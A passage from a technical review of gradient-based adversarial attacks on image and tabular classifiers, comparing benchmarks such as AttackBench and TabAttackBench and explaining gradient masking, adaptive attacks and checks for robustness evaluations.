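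Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. AutoPGD, a fixed-budget attack, does well in three norms, so adding a search over budgets to such an attack can be as effective as designing a minimum-perturbation attack.

The next table shows the older attacks on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five models. Where several implementations exist, it gives the best and worst.

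| Attack | L2, best | L2, worst | L-infinity, best | L-infinity, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2% | 37.9% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Basic iterative | 88.3% | 22.6% | 94.6% | one version |
| PGD | 83.0% | 54.7% | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| DeepFool | 40.7% | 32.3% | 46.8% | one version |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.8% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

Under the L-infinity norm, the basic iterative method and PGD scored within five points of the top-scoring attack. DeepFool's averages include scores of about 1% on a model with gradient masking, but even on the undefended model it scored only 67% in both norms.

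Some attacks use far fewer queries than the cap allows. FGSM used 60, including the search over budgets. On the undefended model, the original DeepFool code used an average of 28, while AutoPGD used almost 1,900 to score 97.9% in L2. The trust region attack, which adjusts its step size according to how well the gradient predicted the effect of the last step, was among the attacks that used the fewest queries. It scored 84.9% in L-infinity on the same model with 24 queries, compared with 56.2% for FGSM.

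The cap has the opposite effect on Carlini-Wagner. It allows only about 1% of the 180,000 queries in the first table, so Cinà and colleagues shortened both the search over c and the runs. Their score is for this shortened attack, and the full version would probably do better.

Attacks with the same number of queries can take different amounts of time. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the basic iterative method in Foolbox and PGD in AdvLib each made 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, but Foolbox took 692 seconds and AdvLib took 261. This is probably because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own budget. The two took almost the same time when run on one image at a time.

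### Different code for the same attack

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original AutoPGD code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored about 26%. ART's version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored lower than AdvLib's version, with 36.2% against 95.9% in L2 and 39.1% against 97% in L-infinity. The original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version uses the difference-of-logits ratio.

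Some implementations also waste queries. ART's Carlini-Wagner code computes the gradients of two logits separately and then subtracts them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, five implementations of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack scored 95.2%, 88.6%, 81.3%, 77.0% and 44.8%.

Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors but list only three:

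- The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- The L0 version of FMN in Foolbox can crash when it applies the size limit.

The query counts show further failures. In the L2 test on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes. It was credited with success on 5.4% of images, about the share that the model misclassifies without an attack. The attack evidently never got past searching for a starting point, so its low rank is weak evidence about the method's quality. In the earlier L0 tests, the same method came closest to matching σ-zero.

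The low scores are not always reliable. On the same model, AutoPGD in TorchAttacks made one forward pass and no backward passes and had a success rate of 5.2%, but its published L2 score is 66.2%. Under the formula, an attack that fools no additional images should score zero. The leading attacks succeeded on almost every image, so whatever caused this discrepancy probably affects them much less.

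*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a short follow-up by the AttackBench team, relates these problems to the European AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. It names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and AutoPGD as consistently the best attacks. This claim is too broad for PDPGD, which came last in L0 on CIFAR-10 and averaged only 76% in L2.

### Combining attacks within a query limit

AttackBench scores each attack alone, but two strong attacks may succeed on the same images, while a weaker one may succeed on images that both miss. In a July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries among several minimum-perturbation attacks. They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

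The researchers start with no attacks. At each step, they give one attack more queries, up to 1,000 per run, choosing the increase that raises the combined AttackBench score most per added query. If 400 more queries for one attack would add two points and 100 more for another would add one, they choose the second. The runs can include random restarts and searches towards particular wrong classes. The researchers save the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble extends the previous one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later.

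The pool includes a new minimum-perturbation version of AutoPGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure. In L0, σ-zero gets 3,200 of the first 4,000 queries. DDN led AttackBench in L2, but the L2 ensembles leave it out, presumably because the other attacks already found most of the adversarial examples it could find.

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack using the AttackBench score for the whole curve and robust accuracy at the standard perturbation size, such as 8/255 for L-infinity on CIFAR-10. The table shows the number of test models, out of 13, on which the ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

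| Norm | Curve, 4,000 queries | Curve, 12,000 queries | Standard size, 4,000 queries | Standard size, 12,000 queries | AutoAttack's queries at standard size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 2 | 10 | 219–3,682 |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 372–7,006 |
| L-infinity | 9 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 192–6,691 |

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and stops working on an image once one succeeds, so it uses about 200 queries per image on a weak model and several thousand on a strong one.

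At the standard size, the ensembles are clearly better only in L2, where with 12,000 queries they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. In L1, the smallest ensemble used more queries than AutoAttack on every test model and matched it on only two. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger than even the largest ensemble. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 32.2% robust accuracy after 3,244 queries, while the ensemble left 33.1% after 12,000.

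The ensembles are better for measuring the whole curve, because AutoAttack needs a new run for each perturbation size. To compare the curves, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten sizes per model and drew straight lines between the results, which adds some error to AutoAttack's score. The ensembles also cover the L0 norm, which AutoAttack does not.

The researchers suggest saving queries by stopping some evaluations early when comparing defences. More queries can only lower a model's measured curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new one without running the other 8,000. This assumes the established defence's curve is accurate, since a stronger attack could lower it too.

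### How perturbation size changes the ranking of defences

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at each of the ten sizes. On CIFAR-10 with the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking across those sizes. On ImageNet with the L-infinity norm, all ten shifted by at least two.

For example, under the 12,000-query ensemble at an L2 size of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained only against L-infinity attacks keeps 70.3% accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks keeps 58.9%. At larger sizes, the second model becomes the more robust of the two.

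Counting every change in rank exaggerates the importance of some of them. Each test used 1,000 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and closely matched models can swap places by chance. The range also includes perturbation sizes far from the standard one. In L-infinity, the researchers found only one pair of models whose order reversed above the standard size.

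The proposed Defense Optimality Index ranks defences without choosing a perturbation size. For each image, it finds the smallest perturbation that fools each model and takes the largest of these. The resulting values describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one. The index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. The two models above score 59.5% and 60.4% in L2, so they are almost level, but their order is the reverse of that at size 0.5.

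An evaluator who averages over the curve still has to decide which perturbations matter. The index gives equal weight to equal ranges of perturbation size, including large perturbations that may make the image unrecognisable. It also has to be computed separately for each norm. A model trained against L1 attacks scores 81.9% in L1, the highest on CIFAR-10, but only 43.3% in L-infinity, where it ranks 16th of 20. An evaluator who knows which perturbations an attacker can make should therefore look first at the part of the curve that covers them.

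### Scores depend on the pool of attacks

Both benchmarks score each attack against the best result in their own pool, so adding an attack can change every score. Suppose a third attack lowers the best distance on image 4 of the five-image example from 0.04 to 0.02. Attack P's score then falls from 95% to 86%, and attack Q's from 85% to 77%. Scores from AttackBench are therefore not comparable with those from Scionis and colleagues. If every attack in a pool has the same weakness, they can all score well and still miss much smaller perturbations.

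The query limits also exclude the computation needed to build the pool. In L-infinity, Scionis and colleagues could run four attack configurations with up to 15 variants each and up to 1,000 queries per variant, for as many as 60,000 queries per image on every model used to choose the ensemble.

The existing scores provide no direct evidence about integrated gradients. AttackBench's L0 results also omit the closest older alternatives to IUA, JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, although AttackBench lists JSMA among its attacks.

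IUA could run unchanged under AttackBench's cap of 2,000 queries. After using 100 queries for the IG scores, it would have 1,900 left, enough for 950 steps at two queries each. At one step per value, it could free every pixel of an MNIST image but less than a third of the values in a CIFAR-10 image. At ten steps per value, it could free only 95 values, fewer than it changed on many MNIST images. σ-zero, with the same 2,000 queries, would be the natural attack to compare it with.

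TAIG is less suited to AttackBench. It uses a fixed perturbation budget, so the search over budgets would leave about 200 queries per run, enough for three steps of 30 gradients each. TAIG is also designed to fool models other than the one it attacks, and AttackBench doesn't measure that.

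## When an attack fails although the model is not robust

Researchers have often taken a weak attack's failure as evidence that a model is robust. An attack can miss adversarial examples because the model's gradients are useless for finding them or because the search itself goes wrong.

### Gradients that do not help

The simplest form of gradient masking is the saturation described earlier, where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero and the attack needs a loss on the logits instead. Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a very long computation, such as a loop that cleans it pixel by pixel.

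Some components have no useful derivative. If a defence rounds both inputs of the two-input classifier to the nearest 0.1, tiny input changes no longer affect the margin, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. Yet the classifier is hardly more robust, because the smallest L-infinity perturbation that causes an error has only risen from 0.143 to 0.15.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacks such defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, while the backward pass replaces the component without a useful gradient with a similar smooth function. Here the backward pass can treat the rounding as if it left the inputs unchanged, which restores the margin's gradient of (3, −4). A step of 0.16 then moves the input to (0.44, 0.56). The defence rounds this to (0.4, 0.6), where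 the margin is −0.4.

A random component in the model can also make an attack fail, because the gradient changes every time the model runs. If the gradient for one input value is 3, −2, 2 and 1 in four runs, an attack that uses only the second run moves the value the wrong way. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs, which gives +1 in this example.

### Searches that stall or return the wrong point

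An attack can also fail when the gradients are good. If it takes too few steps, or its steps are too small, it stops before it reaches the decision boundary.

An attack sometimes finds an adversarial example but does not return it. If the margins after four steps are 0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, the third point fools the model because its margin is negative, but the last does not. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point, so that code would report a failure here. A wrapper that keeps the best point, like AttackBench's, fixes this.

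### Defences that fell to better attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

Two years later, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all 13 defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They needed only existing techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences.

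The examples below all use an L-infinity size of about 8/255. The first three come from the 2018 study and the last from the 2020 study.

| Defence | Why ordinary attacks failed | Change to the attack | Claimed accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | It turns each input value into a string of ones and zeros | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | The gradient is random | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
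| PixelDefend | It cleans the image in a very long computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Tiny changes to the image make the output jump | Gradient averaged over nearby points | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Adversarial training alone gives about 50% accuracy in this setting, so adding thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the thermometer model was trained against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

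The attack on k-Winners-Take-All averaged gradients at 20,000 nearby points for each of 100 steps. This comes to about four million queries per image, or 2,000 times AttackBench's cap. A benchmark with a query limit can therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence whose gradients take many queries to estimate.

Attacks on other defences needed a new objective. One detector added noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits changed too much. It caught ordinary attacks because PGD produced unusually confident errors and Carlini-Wagner stopped so close to the decision boundary that noise changed the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that made the image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 10–17% of these examples, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

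### Checks that any evaluation can run

Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend several checks that need no knowledge of how a defence works:

- **Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks.** If FGSM fools more images than PGD at the same perturbation size, PGD is probably stuck at a poor local maximum.
- **White-box attacks should beat transfer attacks and attacks that use no gradients.** If they don't, the model's gradients are probably misleading. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its own paper, with 80% accuracy under a white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack.
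- **Success should rise with perturbation size and reach 100%.** If some images survive at any size, the attack is broken.
- **Doubling the number of steps should not change the result.** If success rises, the attack had not finished.
- **Random noise should not find what gradients miss.** Trying 10,000 or more random perturbations per image can expose a failed search.

Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, because average success rates can hide an attack's failure on images where the model is not robust. Two attacks that each succeed on 50% of the images may succeed on entirely different halves, in which case the model is not robust on any of them.

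The third check needs an iterative attack because FGSM can fail at a large perturbation size just by overshooting, as it did on the curved two-input classifier. The second check can also miss a problem, because a transfer attack is weak when its surrogate is poor, and randomised defences defeat many attacks that use no gradients.

Passing every check does not prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five warning signs Athalye and colleagues published miss some defences that add random noise to the network.

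### Diagnosing an invented table

Suppose a paper reports these results for a new CIFAR-10 defence on 1,000 images. PGD uses cross-entropy and starts from the original image.

| Attack | L-infinity size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 66% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.5 | 58% |
| Transfer from an undefended network | 8/255 | 34% |

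The paper reports 61% robust accuracy. The evaluation passes two checks, since PGD succeeds more often than FGSM and doubling its steps doesn't change the result. But the transfer attack succeeds more often than PGD, and the model still classifies 58% of images correctly when the perturbation limit is large enough to turn every image grey. Whatever the cause of PGD's failure, the transfer result shows that robust accuracy is at most 34%.

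The likely cause is a gradient of exactly zero on about 580 images. PGD can't move those images with any number of steps or any perturbation size, which explains why extra steps don't help and why accuracy hardly falls at size 0.5. The convergence check passes only because the attack never changes these images.

To test this, the evaluator should count the zero gradients and check whether the true class has a computed probability of exactly 1 on those images. If it does, the outputs are saturated, and PGD needs a loss on logits. A rounding step inside the model is a less likely cause, because it would block the gradient on every image, including those where PGD succeeded. A random component would probably make the results vary from run to run. After changing the loss, the evaluator should repeat all the checks, since the first problem may have masked a second.

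### Automatic indicators of failure

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of diagnosis into six automatic tests:

| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | BPDA or a loss on logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by an average of 10% or more within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradient |
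| Silent success | An earlier point fooled the model but the last one did not | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a simplified model but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no size limit | Change the loss |

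The evaluator runs the first two tests on a few images before the attack, and the next three afterwards. If all five find nothing and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the last test. The first five remedies are mostly routine, though attacking a full defence can require a new loss or surrogate. Finding a loss that lets the attack escape a bad local optimum is also hard to automate.

The researchers applied the tests to seven defences with known or suspected flaws, using 100 images for each. The table gives four of these defences' robust accuracy under the original attack, two standard AutoPGD attacks and the repaired attack.

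| Defence | Original | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, logit ratio | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Distillation had saturated the model's outputs, and using the logits instead fixed the attack. For Ensemble Diversity, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 was enough. Deep Neural Rejection tends to give its classes nearly equal scores, which makes the denominator of the logit ratio tiny and weakens the attack. Neither AutoPGD loss is therefore reliable on its own.

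The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered two indicators, which suggested that 9% was too high. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which used ten times as many nearby points, supports this.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences, five of them available through RobustBench. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, AutoPGD failed on two to five of the ten images they tried for each of those five models, and on all ten for the sixth. They concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. These failures show that AutoPGD can get stuck on these models, but not how much their accuracy at 8/255 is overstated, if at all.

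Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack more directly in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modify the network slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed. An evaluator can run this test before anyone has found a stronger attack.

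### What the path of an attack reveals

Recording the loss, gradient and prediction at every PGD step shows where a search stalls, but the model's robustness is harder to judge from these records.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) records 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One network was trained on adversarial examples of L-infinity size 0.1 and another on examples of size 0.2. Against attacks of size 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, yet their average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reveal robustness, while the number of attack steps before the first error clearly separates the models.

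The experiment doesn't support either conclusion well, because the curves come from attacks of size 0.1. At that size the two models have nearly the same robust accuracy, 72.98% and 75.26%, so we should expect similar loss curves. Of the images each model initially classified correctly, about 85% and 89% were still classified correctly after the full attack, so the number of steps to failure can't separate the models much.

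Early in the attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the first model and 0.20 for the second, although the second was far more robust at size 0.2. An unstable gradient direction is therefore not proof of masking.

### Reinforcement learning as a defence

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding them for picking the correct class, with some picks made at random. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD with L2 perturbations of size 7.0, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training. The reward-trained network had smaller gradients, and successive gradients often pointed in opposing directions.

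Most of this gain is masking, as the other attacks show:

| Attack on the six-layer network | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 size 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Same attack, transferred from the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| PGD, L-infinity size 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, L-infinity size 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |

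The transfer attack does far better than white-box PGD, so the second check fails. The last row gives stronger evidence that PGD failed. Changing every value by 16/255 gives an L2 size of 3.48, so every perturbation in that test also fits within an L2 budget of 3.5. The network's true robust accuracy within that budget is therefore at most 4.18%, but L2 PGD measured 65.52%.

The attack seems to have been weak even without the defence. By the same reasoning, the ordinary network's accuracy at an L2 size of 3.5 is at most 0.29%, but L2 PGD reduced it only to 14.26%. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at size 7.0. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture, but in the tests by Rony and colleagues, Carlini-Wagner left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 0.2% accuracy at an L2 size of just 0.5. Very small gradients are one possible cause. An L2 step divides the gradient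 by its length, and code that prevents division by zero can make the step too short when the gradient is very small. An L-infinity step uses only the gradient's signs, so it avoids this problem.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone hides adversarial examples without removing them, and they recommend combining it with adversarial training. Masking of L2 PGD cannot explain the combined method's gain in accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, it kept 36.27% accuracy under AutoPGD, compared with 24.87% for ordinary adversarial training. Under attacks transferred from the ordinary network, the figures were 30.88% and 9.53%.

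The cause of that gain is less clear. The reinforcement-learning models trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the others for 100, so longer training may explain some of it. On CIFAR-100, the combined version did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training under AutoPGD with cross-entropy (17.95% against 19.02%) and slightly better under the targeted version. The study includes no attack designed specifically for the new defence, although such attacks broke many earlier defences.

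### Rounding and DMS

Saving an adversarial example can undo it because formats such as PNG and JPEG usually round brightness to whole levels (see the section on minimum-perturbation attacks).

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS* (Do More Steps), choose the direction of rounding to preserve the attack. Their method computes the gradient of the attack's loss at the adversarial example, then rounds each value up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. For example, 100.3 becomes 101 if the gradient is positive and 100 if it is negative.

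If the rounded image no longer fools the model, DMS computes integrated gradients scores with a reference image one brightness level above the current image, then raises the 20% of values with the highest scores by one level. It repeats this with a reference one level below and lowers the top 20%.

The results below are success rates for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-100 after different kinds of rounding:

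| Network | Nearest integer | Always down | By gradient | By gradient, then IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 24.08% | 88.64% | 99.16% | 99.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.17% | 92.56% | 99.89% | 99.89% |
| VGG-16 | 73.72% | 94.32% | 100% | 100% |

Rounding to the nearest integer probably reduces Carlini-Wagner's success so much because many of its changes are less than half a level. Always rounding down erases small increases but enlarges small decreases to a full level, which may be why it preserves more of the attack. PGD lost much less. Its success rate on Inception-v3 was 98.21% after rounding to the nearest integer and 100% with DMS.

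Nearly all the improvement comes from the gradient step. Across seven attacks on the three networks, the IG step raised success in seven of 21 cases, by at most 0.56 percentage points, although success was already close to its maximum. The IG scores should also be almost the same as ordinary gradients here, because the reference is only one level away. Every value moves the same distance along the path, except values already at the limit, and the gradient can change little over such a short path. DMS is therefore weak evidence that averaging gradients helps.

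Gradient rounding also makes the perturbation larger, because it acts as an extra attack step that changes each value by up to one level. On a 32-by-32 colour image, this can increase the L2 size by as much as 0.22, which is more than the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation of 0.154 that Rony and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. A fair comparison of rounding methods should therefore report the perturbation size after rounding as well as the success rate.

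## Which kinds of data the comparisons cover

Most gradient-based attacks, and most comparisons between them, began with images. Tables, graphs and text differ from images in ways that affect how an attack works and what its success means.

### Where each attack began

The table below lists the datasets and models used in the paper that introduced each attack. The last two rows list attacks that use IG on other kinds of data. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) attacks graphs, and *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) attacks question-answering systems.

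| Attack | First datasets | First models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Shallow softmax classifier, deeper networks |
| Basic iterative | ImageNet | Inception v3 |
| PGD | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional networks, many with adversarial training |
| DeepFool | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Fully connected and convolutional networks |
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Convolutional networks, including Inception v3 |
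| JSMA | MNIST | One convolutional network |
| IFPA and IUA | NSL-KDD, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Network with four hidden layers, small convolutional network, ResNet-18 |
| TAIG | ImageNet | ResNet-50 and other convolutional networks |
| MIG | ImageNet | Convolutional networks and vision transformers |
| IG-JSMA | Cora-ML, Citeseer, Polblogs (graphs) | Two-layer graph network |
| IG attacks on questions | VQA 1.0, WikiTableQuestions, SQuAD | Three question-answering networks |

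All five older attacks that Wang and colleagues compared with IUA were originally used for image classification. IFPA and IUA are the only attacks in the table originally used on tabular data, and Wang and colleagues tested only one tabular dataset. They also used only undefended networks and images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The table does not cover speech, medical records or loan applications.

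### Four attacks on five networks

*Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), repeating each test five times. The table gives each network's clean accuracy in percent, then the percentage points it lost under each attack. Each cell lists the results for the three datasets in the order above.

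| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 / 87 / 39 | 68 / 54 / 24 | 33 / 24 / 32 | 91 / 76 / 27 | 11 / 32 / 12 |
| LeNet | 91 / 82 / 48 | 11 / 43 / 29 | 1 / 25 / 37 | 93 / 72 / 27 | 6 / 28 / 18 |
| Simple CNN | 96 / 89 / 61 | 84 / 64 / 43 | 86 / 45 / 43 | 72 / 83 / 44 | 86 / 78 / 45 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 / 84 / 18 | 8 / 65 / 3 | 3 / 75 / 11 | 96 / 54 / 11 | 17 / 75 / 5 |
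| VGG11 | 96 / 87 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 31 | 15 / 74 / 38 | 93 / 78 / 31 | 2 / 13 / 15 |

On average over the 15 cases, accuracy fell by 63 points under DeepFool, 39 under FGSM, 36 under PGD and 30 under Carlini-Wagner. Zarras et al. conclude that DeepFool had the strongest effect. But FGSM and PGD limit the size of their perturbations, while DeepFool does not. Zarras et al. do not measure perturbation size and note only that DeepFool's perturbations were easier to see.

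Several results suggest that some of the attacks were weak. PGD lowered accuracy less than FGSM did in six of the 15 cases, which should not happen if both have the same budget and PGD takes enough steps. Carlini-Wagner lowered VGG11's accuracy on MNIST by only two points, which Zarras et al. attribute to the network's depth. But DeepFool lowered it by 93 points, so nearly all of those images have adversarial examples that Carlini-Wagner missed. Carlini-Wagner follows a gradient at every step, although Zarras et al. suggest that it does not rely heavily on gradients. They acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks for each model.

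MobileNetV2 was only 18% accurate on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, so its three-point loss under FGSM doesn't show that it is robust. One figure for LeNet on MNIST must be wrong, because a network with 91% accuracy cannot lose 93 points.

### Why L-infinity steps suit tables badly

An L-infinity attack may change every input value by up to the same amount, which suits pixels but not table columns with different units. Scaling each column to run from 0 to 1 does not solve this. If a loan table has ages from 18 to 90 and incomes from $0 to $1 million, a change of 0.05 means 3.6 years of age or $50,000 of income, which is enough to more than double the income of someone who earns $40,000.

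Categorical columns cause a different problem. Suppose a table of network connections has one column for each of three protocols, TCP, UDP and ICMP, and codes TCP as (1, 0, 0). With a budget of 0.3, PGD can turn this into (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which is not a protocol, and rounding turns it back into TCP. Switching to UDP requires changing two columns by 1 each. A budget that allows this also lets every numerical column take any value in its range.

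Columns can also depend on each other. In NSL-KDD, one column counts recent connections to the same host, and another gives the share of those connections that had a certain error. If the count is 4, the share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, but PGD changes the two columns independently.

### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) ran the five older attacks on 11 tabular datasets, with random noise for comparison. Three datasets mix numbers and categories: Adult (census records), COMPAS (criminal-justice records) and Electricity (power prices). The other eight contain only numbers, and none of the 11 concerns network traffic. The four models were logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. Their accuracy on unaltered data ranged from 64% to 97%.

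Besides the success rate, the benchmark has four measures of how noticeable the changes are, and lower is better for each:

- Proximity is the L2 size of the perturbation.
- Sparsity is the share of columns that the attack changes.
- Deviation is the share of rows whose perturbation is unusually large, given how the columns normally vary together.
- Sensitivity divides each column's change by that column's standard deviation and adds up the results, so changes to columns that rarely vary count for more.

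Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns. Suppose two columns each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although both perturbations have the same L2 and L-infinity sizes. Deviation can therefore detect some changes that break the usual relationship between columns, but it cannot enforce an exact rule.

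FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD had the highest success rates overall. They beat DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on Adult and COMPAS, and on four of the numerical datasets FGSM did about as well as the iterative methods. On Electricity, even Carlini-Wagner succeeded almost every time against three of the four models. Elsewhere it sometimes barely beat random noise, probably because it ran for only ten steps at each of ten values of c. The success rates include rows the model misclassified before the attack, so an attack that changed nothing would score 36% against the least accurate model.

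The basic iterative method failed one of the standard checks. Against FT-Transformer on a particle-physics dataset, its success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as the budget grew. He et al. fixed this by reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20.

The attacks that succeeded most often also made the most noticeable changes. On the Adult dataset, the mean L2 size of the changes was at most 0.13 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.30–0.41 for DeepFool, and 0.64 or more for the other three attacks, whose deviation was at or near 100%. He and colleagues combined the four measures into one score and plotted it against the success rate. They call DeepFool the most balanced attack because it most consistently combined a high success rate with changes that were hard to notice.

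One weakness of this ranking is that an attack can rank well by doing well on only one of the four measures. Lower scores are better, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of its parts is low. An attack that scores 0.01 on one measure and 1 on the other three gets about 0.04, while an attack that scores 0.3 on all four gets 0.3.

The attacks also had different limits on perturbation size. He and colleagues say they used 0.3 for the three L-infinity attacks and 1 for the other two, but some of their results are impossible at 0.3. One dataset has five columns, so a limit of 0.3 allows an L2 size of at most 0.67, yet the mean L2 size of PGD's perturbations against logistic regression was 1.27. They list 1 as the best limit for PGD there. On a breast-cancer dataset, PGD's perturbations of FT-Transformer's inputs were six times as large as the basic iterative method's.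 He and colleagues attribute this to how PGD searches, but the best limits they list are 1 for PGD and 0.1 for the basic iterative method.

He and colleagues' explanation of how PGD handles categories is also doubtful. PGD changed about half of the category columns in the mixed datasets, while FGSM changed almost none when attacking the neural networks. They attribute this to PGD's projection step, but its random start is a simpler explanation. The random start moves a column at 0 up or down with equal probability. Clipping resets negative values to 0, but positive ones stay changed even if their gradients are zero. FGSM's results suggest that the gradients were zero, perhaps because the code converted the columns back into category labels before passing them to the network.

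### DeepFool's different results on NSL-KDD

DeepFool did well in TabAttackBench but had a success rate of 44% on NSL-KDD in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because TabAttackBench gives attacks credit for small changes and a success rate does not. DeepFool made small changes in both comparisons, and on Adult and COMPAS it also succeeded less often than the L-infinity attacks.

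The data may also matter, since 84 of NSL-KDD's 122 columns encode categories, while eight of the 11 TabAttackBench datasets have no categories. The published DeepFool algorithm also does not skip rows that the model already misclassifies, which make up 21% of the NSL-KDD test set, so it may have changed some wrong predictions to right ones.

The cause could also be a fault in the code, such as the clipping that may have undone DeepFool's perturbations in Wang and colleagues' image tests. Running one implementation with the same settings on NSL-KDD and Adult would help separate the effect of the data from that of the code.

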